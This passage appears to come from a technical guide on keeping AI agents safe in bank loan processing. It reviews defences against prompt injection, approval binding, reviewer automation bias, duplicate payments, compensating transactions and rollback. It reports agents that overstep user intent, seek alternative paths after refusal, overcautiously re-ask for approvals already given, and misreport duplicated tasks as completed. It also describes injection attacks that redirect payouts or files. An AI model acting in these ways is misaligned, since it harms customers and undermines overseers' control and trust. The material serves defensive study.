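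*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated the system's rules. Without attacks, the two versions of RTBAS reduced the agent's overall usefulness by 10% and 7.4%. They did much worse in the messaging service Slack, completing only 22% and 33% of tasks, because many of those tasks involved acting on text from untrusted websites. The test skipped every call that needed the user's permission, so a system with people available to answer would complete more. On banking tasks, RTBAS roughly doubled the running time and cost.

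One possible injection in the tests went untracked because it was in text written by the user, which the researchers had labelled as trusted. A bank could make the same mistake by trusting everything a loan officer pastes into a request, including paragraphs copied from the applicant's email.

Agent-Sentry learns from records of earlier runs instead of using rules that developers write for each tool. It checks whether the order of actions and the sources of their arguments resemble legitimate work, then compares sensitive values with those seen before. A language model judges the remaining cases. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) report that Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, but they fitted and tested the system on the same runs. On runs it had not seen, the same rule-based version blocked 93.2% of attacks and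 allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs. A machine-learning version allowed only 69.1% of legitimate runs, partly because it had few training examples.

Agent-Sentry may also miss a fake invoice that looks like a real one but contains the attacker's account number, so it is a poor sole control for payouts. Comparing the payout account with the verified one is simpler and stronger. Agent-Sentry could be more useful for spotting unusual actions that no rule covers.

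### When everything becomes untrusted

Under the strict labelling rule, once the agent reads an uploaded statement, everything it writes afterwards is labelled untrusted, including a request to pay the right amount into the verified account. Researchers call this label creep. In the FIDES tests, adding label rules to an ordinary agent cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES completed 52.5%, an improvement on strict labelling alone.

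Dividing the work between agents helps. For example, one agent can read the uploads while another, which never sees their text, prepares the payout. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread of restrictive labels in every arrangement they tried. Sending messages through a central coordinator increased the spread, because the coordinator picked up labels from every agent. No arrangement removed the problem. The simulation used no language models, so it does not show how much usefulness a bank would regain.

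Summaries also need to keep trusted and untrusted material apart. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising the two separately or tracking the source of each claim. The officer's instructions would then stay trusted even if the same history included a bank statement.

Another remedy is to work out which inputs affected an output and keep only their labels. In tests with a small model, *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels this way but missed a real connection in 3.9% of runs. That error rate might be acceptable for filing documents, but the bank should keep the strict rule for payout accounts.

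*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that can ask the user to endorse an untrusted document once instead of approving each later action. If an email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of ten. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA required up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than existing designs.

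Endorsing a whole document is risky for a lender, because an officer who endorses a 40-page set of statements also endorses any text the officer did not notice. It is safer to show the officer the income figure beside the matching part of the scan and ask for an endorsement of that figure alone.

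## Asking for confirmation and making the answer binding

Permissions can stop the agent from paying out the loan until somebody has confirmed the payment. This protects the bank only if the payment that goes out is the one that was confirmed, and if the person confirming it is likely to notice a mistake. Researchers have found failures of both kinds.

### What a confirmation contains

When the agent asks an officer to approve the loan and she clicks "yes", she may only mean that the business can afford to borrow $40,000. The agent could still treat her answer as permission to pay the money into the account from the accountant's email, to pay it twice, or to pay it next month after the business has closed. If she instead confirms "pay $40,000 to account 55120467, once, today", she permits none of these.

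Coding agents have the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that blocks risky actions unless the user has authorised them. In most of the misses the company examined, the check correctly classified the action as risky but wrongly treated it as authorised. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

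A complete confirmation for the payout might look like this:

```
confirmation:  LN-20931-payout
action:        pay_out
amount:        $40,000
account:       55120467
approver:      loan officer D. Novak
evidence:      signed contract, identity result, account check
conditions:    identity check still valid; no hold on the application
confirmed:     5 March, 14:10
expires:       5 March, 17:00
uses allowed:  1
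```

The harness also saves a copy of each piece of evidence and its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If somebody swaps the signed contract for another version, the hashes no longer match and the confirmation lapses. The expiry time limits how much can change between Novak's answer and the payment. The conditions cover changes that might happen before then, such as a hold that the fraud team places at 14:30. If Novak lowers the amount to $35,000, the bank needs a confirmation of the edited payment, because her answer no longer matches the original payment.

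*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for any action that software cannot undo. Its record also includes the policy version in force and the route by which the work reached the approval step. The route matters when different applications need different approvers. For example, if the bank requires a compliance officer to approve loans to businesses registered abroad, a loan officer's approval should not release one.

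European payment law already requires something like this when customers pay online. Under the "dynamic linking" rule in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the customer must see the amount and the payee, and the code that authorises the payment must be specific to both. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, as the European Banking Authority explained in answer to a question about files with thousands of accounts. The rule does not govern how a bank's staff confirm a loan payout, but it is a good model for that.

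### Checking the confirmation before the payment

A confirmation binds the agent only if the agent cannot pay without it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore give the credential for the final action to a separate piece of ordinary software and keep it away from the agent. For the payout, the check could work like this:

1. The agent requests the payment and gives the confirmation's reference number.
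2. The software fetches the confirmation from the bank's records. It ignores anything the agent has written about what Novak agreed to.
3. It compares the requested action, amount and account with the confirmation, and the stored hashes with the current files.
4. It checks that the confirmation has not expired, that nobody has used or withdrawn it, and that every condition still holds.
5. If everything matches, it marks the confirmation as used and sends the payment. Otherwise it blocks the payment and returns the case to an officer.

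The evidence for this design is still limited. The researchers tested part of the check on 999 artificial workflow plans, some with deliberate faults such as a missing approval step, and it sorted all of them correctly. They also rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past cases in code review, translation and writing assistance. They have not compared the design with an approval system in live use.

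Reusing approvals would spare reviewers from repeated requests, but they don't always decide the same way twice. A system that reused an earlier decision whenever the relevant inputs matched would have skipped 72% of the reviews of writing suggestions, and in about 38% of those the person had decided differently. In code review, exact matches were so rare that the system would have skipped under 1%. Some of the disagreements were probably matters of taste, since writers can reasonably accept a suggestion one day and reject it the next. But reuse is a particularly bad idea for payouts, because a second request that matches the first exactly may be a duplicate payment.

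### Approvals left undone and refusals ignored

Two duties follow from a person's answer, according to Deng and colleagues. Refused work must not happen, even if the agent later reverses it. Approved work must be completed within a set number of steps, provided that it is still possible and its conditions still hold. At any point, the work still owed is

actions approved in the latest decision − actions completed

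If an agent proposes to pay out a $40,000 loan and change the applicant's registered address, and an officer approves the payout but refuses the address change, the agent has to make the payment and leave the address unchanged. Doing nothing would respect the refusal but leave the applicant waiting for the money.

The researchers tested both duties at three levels. The model must request the approved action, the harness must run it, and any fixed workflow around them must act on the person's answer.

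| Level | Test | Refused work that went ahead | Approved work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 100 retail cases with each of three models, run once with approval and once with refusal | 0 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
| Harness: Google ADK | Two approvals sent in one combined reply | None reported | One of the two actions, in all 9 runs |
| Harness: CrewAI | Work resumed after a pause for approval | 0 of 672 | 336 of 672 |
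| Workflow: n8n | 59 public workflows | 4 of 59 | Excluded from the count |

Most of the models' seven failures came from excessive caution or losing track of the work. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order and then asked again about another whose cancellation the customer had already approved. In another, it found a price difference and asked the customer to confirm, which was arguably right. Claude Haiku 5.5 twice asked for confirmation it already had. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash finished everything. In 3,300 further runs, all with approval, the three models left 68 unfinished, or about 2%.

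Listing in the prompt what the customer has approved and what the agent has completed may help. With this list, all three models finished every one of their 150 runs. They had already come close with the original prompt, so the improvement could be chance, but the list is easy to add.

The harness failures were more serious because the model had worked correctly. In Google ADK, a software kit for building agents, a person approved two order cancellations, but only one ran when the replies were sent back together. Both ran when the replies were sent separately. A loan officer who approves several actions with one click could trigger this kind of fault.

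CrewAI, another such product, saved the approvals correctly but lost the record that some steps were waiting for them. The fault appeared after a pause in workflows that had parallel branches or a step that selected which branch to run. Once the researchers repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions ran. The 50% failure rate probably reflects the share of test runs that used such workflows rather than the chance that a given CrewAI approval will fail. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph, which the researchers tested on a smaller scale, lost no approved work in the comparable runs.

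n8n is a tool for linking applications into automated workflows, and users share their designs publicly. Three of the four faulty workflows asked for approval but never looked at the answer, so they sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a social media post either way. The fourth did follow a separate branch after a rejection, but that branch set the item's status to "Approved". All four contained an approval step, so an auditor who only looked for one would have passed them.

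When an answer has no effect, the records show where to look for the fault. If the model never requested the approved action, the fault is in the model or its prompt. If the model requested the action but it never ran, the harness lost the request. If the action ran after a refusal, the workflow probably did not use the answer.

### Stale and withdrawn approvals

An officer's approval can become invalid before the agent acts on it. Deng and colleagues tested this with banking tools and Agno, another product for building agents. In one set of cases, a person approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a minimum reserve. Another payment then went through, so the transfer would break the condition. Agno still made the transfer in all four cases with each of the three models.

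In other cases, the person withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. Agno still made the withdrawn transfer in all four cases where the person had originally approved it, again with every model. It ran the stored approval before passing the person's new message to the model, so a more capable model would not have helped. The new transfer also failed to happen twice with GPT-6.1-Sol and eight times with DeepSeek.

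Novak might confirm the loan payout at 14:10, then tell the agent at 14:20 that the applicant has asked to cancel. If her message only appears in the conversation, the payment could go out before the model reads it. The "withdraw" button therefore has to cancel the confirmation in the record that the payment software checks.

The bank needs to check any conditions immediately before the payment. Even then, another transaction could occur between the check and the transfer. If both accounts are on the same ledger, the bank can put the check and the transfer into one database transaction, with isolation strict enough to prevent this. For payments to other banks, it can reserve the money first.

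Approved work can also be left unfinished after a handover. When the main agent passed approved banking work to a specialist agent, the specialist left some of it undone in seven cases with Claude Haiku 5.5, one with DeepSeek and none with GPT-6.1-Sol. The set-up differed between models, so they can't be ranked on these figures.

These results are not estimates of how often approvals fail in real banks. The researchers wrote the approval scenarios and chose situations likely to cause trouble. The banking tests had only four cases of each kind. Many of the CrewAI runs repeated the same tasks, and the four failures among 59 workflows are consistent with a true failure rate from 3% to 16%. The faults were also found in particular software versions, and the suppliers may have fixed them since. The study does show that a harness can record a decision correctly and still fail to carry it out, so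 banks have good reason to test their own harnesses.

### Testing both answers

A bank can turn the researchers' method into a test of its own approval process:

1. Set up a test copy of the bank's systems with an application that is ready for payout.
2. Make two identical copies of that starting state. Approve the payout in one and refuse it in the other, changing nothing else.
3. Look in the payment system and the loan ledger. After the approval there should be exactly one payment of $40,000 to the right account. After the refusal there should be none, including any that the agent made and then reversed.
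4. Repeat the pair with something happening between the answer and the payment: a restart, a new hold, a withdrawn approval, an expired one, a second approval given at the same moment, or a handover to another agent. Change the expected result where necessary. A withdrawn approval, for instance, should lead to no payment.

The test needs both an approval and a refusal, because an agent that never pays would pass every refusal case and one that always pays would pass every ordinary approval case. Both cases start from the same state, so any difference in the result comes from the answer.

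The agent may wrongly report that it has or has not paid the loan, so its closing message is not evidence of what happened. This is also true in live use, where software can look up the payment after each approval and alert staff if it finds none within, say, ten minutes.

Some refusal tests should give the agent another way to reach the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a refusal. It also describes agents that did more than the user asked while staying within their permissions. If an officer refuses a $40,000 payout, two payments of $20,000 should also fail. The refusal therefore has to cover the effect, here any payment on the application, and not only the tool call the officer saw.

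### How often people approve, and what they miss

Binding the agent to an officer's answer is useful only if the answer is good. People who work with automated systems tend to rely too much on the output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias and notes that its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A related problem is approval fatigue, where people who answer many prompts stop reading them.

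The largest recent figures come from coding, where users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post gave 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one confirmation prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a loan officer does. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even with these caveats, 13.6% is very low for commands meant to look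 dangerous.

Reviewers who take more care still miss errors that look like correct work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. An officer who feels sure about a payout may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who has doubts.

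These participants did some checking in 65 of the 71 cases, but they found evidence that could reveal the mistake in only 35, and in five of those they did not recognise its significance. Similarly, an officer who scrolls through the bank statement has done some checking, but to find the misread deposit she has to compare the $85,000 in the agent's summary with the $8,500 on the statement.

Both studies used set tasks with planted errors. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that much of the experimental work in this field does the same. This leaves a gap between the research and what reviewers do at work. Lending is one area with some field evidence.

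### Loan officers who review a model's recommendations

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 18,490 small-business loans that a Chinese lender approved in 2024. An AI model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. One of 24 loan officers then interviewed the applicant online, usually for about 30 minutes, and made the final decision.

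The officers raised the average profit per loan from an estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's recommendations to 13,153 yuan, but they reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. They added more value when they recorded information the model lacked, such as a family's willingness to help with repayments or the reason for an unusual cash movement. They added less when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, when they came from the same place as the borrower, and when they asked for documents the model had already processed. Decisions made in the busiest hours and around public holidays were also slightly worse.

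These figures need some care because the officers approved larger loans than the model recommended, which accounts for much of the variation in profit. The researchers also had to estimate what the model's terms would have earned, and they had no data on refused applicants. The system they studied was a conventional credit model that made recommendations, whereas an agent also reads documents and takes actions. The study is still closer to the $40,000 loan than any of the coding experiments are, and it suggests that officers add most by finding new information.

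Encouraging loan officers to evaluate AI recommendations critically may improve their decisions. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to do this. A general warning about automation bias is probably less effective. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help reviewers stay aware of this bias, but according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), there is a considerable risk that providers will simply issue a notice about it.

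### Designing the review screen

Many approval prompts give people little information about the action they are approving. Some contain only the question "Allow this action?", and most of those in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Even the full command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. The study examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. An uninformative prompt contributed to the problem in 31 of them, and the user had turned prompts off in 80.

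For the payout, the screen should show:

- the exact action: "Pay $40,000 to account 55120467, once, today";
- the account number that staff verified, beside the one in the request;
- the income figure, beside the matching part of the bank statement;
- any check that failed or did not run;
- whether staff can undo the action, which here is "No, once the money reaches another bank";
- buttons to approve, refuse or change the payment.

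The harness should take the account numbers and check results from the bank's systems, not from the agent's summary. If nobody answers, the agent has to wait. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends stating this on the screen so reviewers know silence is not approval.

The guide also suggests a panel that explains why the agent wants to act, but a fluent explanation can persuade a reviewer to accept a bad action. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its automated check reviews the request, partly so that those messages cannot lead the check to a wrong decision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that seeing an agent's steps gave people useful context, but that people could also use those steps to justify relying on the agent too much. For the loan, the system could hide the explanation until the officer has looked at the evidence and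 recorded a provisional answer.

The same researchers built a new screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A bank testing such a screen should measure how many planted errors its officers catch with it rather than ask whether they like it, since they would probably say yes.

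### Keeping reviewers effective

The simplest remedy is to ask less often, as a bank already does if it confirms only the decision and the payout. People also seem to engage more with larger questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, though some of that gap must exist because plans give people more to disagree with. Approving a plan doesn't replace confirming the payout, because a plan like "check the applicant, send the contract and pay" doesn't specify the amount or the account.

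*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often let users choose only between answering permission prompts themselves and handing them to an AI reviewer they can barely control. In an earlier test, one such reviewer, Anthropic's automated check, let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

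The bank can plant false requests in the review queue to measure how many mistakes officers catch, but the payment software must recognise these requests and block them even if somebody approves one. If officers catch 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, so the bank needs to collect results for months before comparing individual officers.

The kind of error planted matters at least as much as the number. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed the planted mistake in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. A bank that plants only glaring errors will overestimate how often mistakes are caught. Copying mistakes that the agent made in testing is a better approach.

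Planted errors may also keep people alert, if they learn about each one soon afterwards. Participants who had just seen the agent make an obvious mistake caught the hidden mistake in the next task in 12 of 24 cases. Those who had one correct task in between caught it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, alertness fades quickly, and an annual training course would do little to maintain it.

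Minimum review times are harder to judge. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the longer time includes fixing the mistake, and nobody forced them to take it. Keeping the "approve" button inactive for two minutes might only make officers wait. The decline after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test gives better support for limiting how many approvals an officer handles without a break.

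Making the officer produce independent evidence is more promising. She could read the monthly income from the scan and type it in before the screen shows the agent's figure. Software would then compare the two, which is the only comparison that would expose the misread deposit. This takes perhaps a minute, and the $85,000 cannot influence her because she has not seen it yet. No study has tested this on loan applications, so a bank should try it with planted errors before relying on it.

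High override rates are as hard to interpret as low ones. The officers in the Chinese study often changed the model's terms and made many loans less profitable, so the bank also needs to know the results of the overrides. Low rates may reflect fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired or under pressure to deliver.

Incentives affect all of these remedies. The FSB draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. The Chinese lender took a similar step in July 2024 by giving the default rate of an officer's loans the same weight as the number approved. Officers then made better use of what they learned from applicants, and favouritism towards borrowers from their home area became less of a problem. But pressure to keep up with colleagues, fatigue and unnecessary changes to the model's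 terms did more harm than before.

A bank with a small budget for this should start with planted errors, to test whether its reviews catch anything, and independent evidence, to address the most likely reason they might not.

### When review adds little

Human review adds little to exact checks that software already does, such as matching account numbers. It also adds little when the reviewer sees only what the agent saw and has no time to look further, or when she could not realistically refuse. If reviewers have to explain every refusal to a sales manager but don't have to explain approvals, they will soon learn to approve whatever they are sent.

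The reviewer's expertise also matters. In the programming study, beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. A junior employee who confirms loans to businesses she does not understand may catch very few of the agent's errors, and her signature could make everyone else less careful.

If software does the exact checks on the payout, the officer can spend their 15 minutes on something the agent cannot settle from the file, such as phoning the applicant about an unusual deposit.

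## Carrying out changes so that errors can be stopped or reversed

Suppose an officer has confirmed the $40,000 payout and the agent sends the payment request, but no reply arrives within 30 seconds. The agent treats the timeout as a failure and sends the request again. The first payment had gone through and only the reply was lost, so the bank pays out $80,000.

A single-use confirmation would block the agent's second request, but it leaves the payment software with the same doubt. After a timeout, the software can't tell whether the request never arrived, is still in progress or has already succeeded. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out what each response would lead to. For the payout, the results are:

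| Response to the timeout | Request never ran | Still in progress | Already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | One payment | One payment | One payment |
| Retry with a different key or none | One payment | Two payments | Two payments |
| Do nothing | No payment | One payment | One payment |

### Making a repeated request count once

The key in the table is an idempotency key, a unique label that makes repeated requests count once. It works as follows:

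1. Before the first attempt, the harness creates a key, such as `LN-20931-payout`, and saves it.
2. The harness sends the key with the payment request.
3. The payment system records the payment and the key in one database transaction, so it cannot store one without the other.
4. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment system returns the result of the first and pays nothing more. If the amount or account has changed, it rejects the request.

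Without an idempotency key, the obvious precaution is to check whether the payment went through before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with nine models and six simulated services, including billing and email. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the frontier models almost always found the write, and they duplicated it in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still in progress, they found nothing, and they retried and created a duplicate in 56% of runs. The duplicate rate was 74% when the network delivered one request twice, a case where no error appears and the agent has no reason to check.

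A better model cannot fully prevent duplicates. To complete the task when the first request never ran, an agent must resend it at some point. If the first request was only delayed, both can go through. Waiting helps only when the maximum delay is short and known. In Li's tests, waiting two minutes before checking prevented nearly all duplicates when the delay was always 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait left duplicates in 16% of runs.

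Keys worked much better. At first, only two of the eleven kinds of write that needed a key accepted one. Once all eleven did, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining problems came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the second, such as by adding "-retry1" to it.

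The harness should therefore choose the key and hide it from the model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two larger models from the same family used the valid key every time.

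*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the idempotency key in code instead of letting the model choose it. The key combines the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a time period. If the harness recomputes the key for a retry in the next period, it gets a different key, and the action may run twice. For a payout, it is simpler to save one key with each confirmation and reuse it for retries.

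Keys also expire. If the payment provider keeps them for 24 hours and a payout times out on Friday evening, the provider could treat a retry on Monday as a new payment. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026), a study of payment software, notes that the longest gap between two attempts must fit within the provider's retention period. Once that period has passed, staff need to find out what happened to the first payment before anyone sends another.

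The receiving system has to support keys that identify repeated requests, because a bank's log cannot make another company's system ignore a duplicate. Support can also vary between two interfaces to the same service. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout protocol that requires a key in its web interface but not in its interface for agents' tools. A repeated request through the second interface could take payment and place the order twice.

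Banks should also check their software libraries for automatic retries. In Li's tests, retries hidden from the model reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The agents were little help in finding duplicates afterwards, since they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

### Splitting the loan into steps with planned compensations

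An idempotency key prevents an action from happening twice, but the bank also has to handle loans that fail halfway. A database transaction cannot reverse the whole loan, because the credit bureau, the email service and the payment network keep their own records. Some databases can be set to hold their changes until all of them are ready, but outside services rarely offer this. Even inside the bank, a transaction kept open throughout a four-day application could lock records that other staff need.

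Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed dividing such work into a series of short transactions, each with a compensating transaction. If T₁ to Tₙ are the steps and C₁ to Cₙ their compensations, the system aims for one of two results:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or, if the work fails after step j,

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the bank has sent the contract for the $40,000 loan but nobody has accepted it yet. The identity system then reports that the applicant's passport was stolen. The harness first places a hold, so that the agent cannot continue towards the payout, and then works backwards:

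| Completed step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the contract | Withdraw the offer in writing | The impostor has a copy of the bank's terms |
| Approved the loan | Record the approval as withdrawn | Both entries, so that staff can see what happened |
| Assessed affordability | Mark the result as invalid | The old calculation, for reference |
| Pulled the credit report | Ask the bureau to delete the inquiry | Other lenders may already have seen it on the victim's file |
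| Passed the identity check | Change the result to failed and keep the hold | The record of the first result |

The compensations depend on the reason for the failure. If the applicant were genuine and had changed her mind, the identity result would be correct and the bank should leave it alone. The bank can write a set of compensations for each common reason and send other cases to staff.

It is risky to let the model work out the compensating action and its inputs after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for using prompts to do this. Although RAC is a competing system, the criticism is fair, because a model that picks the wrong payment to reverse would add a second error to the first.

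A compensation can also fail. It is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains. The agent's one-hour grant may have expired, or the email service may be down. Each compensation therefore needs its own idempotency key, a way to retry and a member of staff who takes over if it keeps failing.

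*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission for its compensation. That would work for withdrawing an unaccepted offer, but it is less suitable for a refund, which is another payment and could also go to the wrong account. The same paper suggests classifying actions in advance as fully, partly or not compensable, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that are not. It also makes sense to put those actions last. In this example the bank loses no money because the payout comes after everything that might reveal the theft.

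### What compensation cannot restore

A saga lets other people see and use each step's results before the whole task is finished. Suppose the approval uses up the bank's lending limit for restaurants, and an underwriter turns down another restaurant the next morning. Withdrawing the first approval frees the money but does not reopen the second application. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a database paper, describes compensation that deliberately leaves such dependent work in place and aims only to return the records to a consistent state. Somebody therefore has to find the second application if the bank wants to reconsider it.

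Disclosure is harder to compensate for. If the agent emails the applicant's bank statements to the wrong person, the bank can ask that person to delete them and can tell the applicant, but neither step undoes the disclosure if the person has already read the statements.

A mistaken refusal may also be impossible to reverse once the applicant has acted on it. Suppose a bank refuses a business owner a three-year, $40,000 loan at 10%, and she borrows the money elsewhere at 18%. Her monthly payment is $1,446 instead of $1,291, so she pays about $5,600 more over the three years. A letter correcting the refusal does not release her from the new loan. The bank could pay her the difference, but if she closed her business instead of borrowing elsewhere, there may be no sensible amount to pay.

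Even a full refund may not undo all the harm from a mistaken charge. If the bank collects a loan instalment twice, the second withdrawal may make the borrower's rent payment fail before the refund arrives. Li's benchmark therefore counts a double charge as an error even if the agent refunds it.

Little research on agents addresses reversing changes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism.

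### Holding outside effects until the checks are complete

The bank needs fewer compensations if it delays actions that it can't take back. A staged effect is one that the software has prepared but holds back until checks are complete. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a system that does this for a whole task. It works in three stages:

1. Prepare: the agent works as usual, but its changes to local records go into a shadow copy. The agent can read its own changes there, while everybody else still sees the original records. Messages, payments and other outside effects go into an outbox and wait. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce each change or message.
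2. Validate: software checks the shadow copy, the outbox and the links between results together.
3. Commit or abort: if the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real records and releases the approved effects. Otherwise it discards the shadow copy and cancels whatever is in the outbox.

The condition for committing a task T is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cₜ stands for the user's intent, the agent's authority and the institution's policy at that moment. E is the set of outside effects, and W and D are the local writes and deletions. Cordon may commit only if the task passes the current rules, every outside effect is still pending, and Cordon can still undo every local change.

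Checking calls together can reveal a violation that no single call shows. In the paper's main example, an agent investigating a system failure reads a log, summarises it and prepares a Slack message to the on-call engineers. Each call is acceptable on its own, but the log contains a secret access key, and the message could pass it on because it is based on the summary. A filter that searches the message for the exact key might miss a reworded or encoded version. Cordon traces the message back through the summary to the log and blocks the message.

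On the loan, the agent may read the credit report, write a summary for the file and email the applicant's accountant about missing documents. The bank allows each of these actions, but if the agent builds the email from the summary, the accountant may learn about debts that the applicant never mentioned. Information-flow labels could catch this leak too. Cordon can also apply rules about totals. In another test, a clean-up command stayed inside a permitted folder but would have deleted too many files, so Cordon discarded the deletions before they took effect.

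Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, all 45 ended in a harmful effect. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 before commit, detected five afterwards and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45.

The researchers built the workflows themselves, around the kinds of risk Cordon is meant to catch, and wrote the versions of the other defences. They tested each workflow against one kind of defence, such as a sandbox or an output filter, so a bank that combined several might have stopped more than 14. None of the risks involved lending. The result is good evidence that the design can work, but does not show that Cordon would catch every harmful combination in a bank.

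The costs depended on how the simulated user answered approval requests:

| Mode | Average time per task | Approval requests in 45 workflows |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 25.6 seconds | 0 |
| Cordon, every request approved | 31.4 seconds | 45 |
| Cordon, risky requests rejected | 23.6 seconds | 36 |

Rejection saved time because it ended some tasks early. Cordon also reduced the amount of text the model processed by 24% to 28%. On standard tests without planted risks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it. A loan officer would take minutes to answer a request, so that wait would probably matter much more to a bank than the few seconds of computing. Every workflow in the timing test contained a risk, so the figures don't show how often Cordon would interrupt ordinary work.

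Cordon protects only actions that pass through it. The bank also can't handle the loan as one staged task, because some steps need a response from outside. The agent can't assess the debts on a credit report while the request for it is still waiting in the outbox, and the applicant can't accept a contract she hasn't received. The bank would need at least two staged tasks, one ending with the contract and another with the payout. If the second fails, the bank still needs a compensating action for the first. Outside effects can also fail separately after release, for example if the email goes out but the payment does not.

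### Rollback that leaves something behind

An aborted task can still influence the agent if the rollback is incomplete. Suppose the agent reads the accountant's email and proposes paying into the new account, but an officer rejects the proposal. The harness restores the loan record and deletes those steps from the conversation. The account number may still be in the agent's memory notes or the full transcript, and a later step could reload it. According to Shah and Kathrotia, a complete rollback has to cover the notes and transcript too.

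A rollback also has to cover the server that runs the model. To save time, servers often store the numerical results of processing earlier text in a key-value (KV) cache. If a session keeps this cache after a rollback, the model can still use text that the rollback removed from the conversation.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether text that an application has removed can still affect what an agent does if it remains in the agent's cache. They gave seven open-weight models nine cases each. In each case, the agent read text naming an attacker as the recipient of a confidential file, the application rejected and removed that part of the work, and the agent then had to deliver the file. The new request never named the attacker, but with the old cache still in place, the agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases. When the researchers rebuilt the cache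 from the remaining conversation, this never happened.

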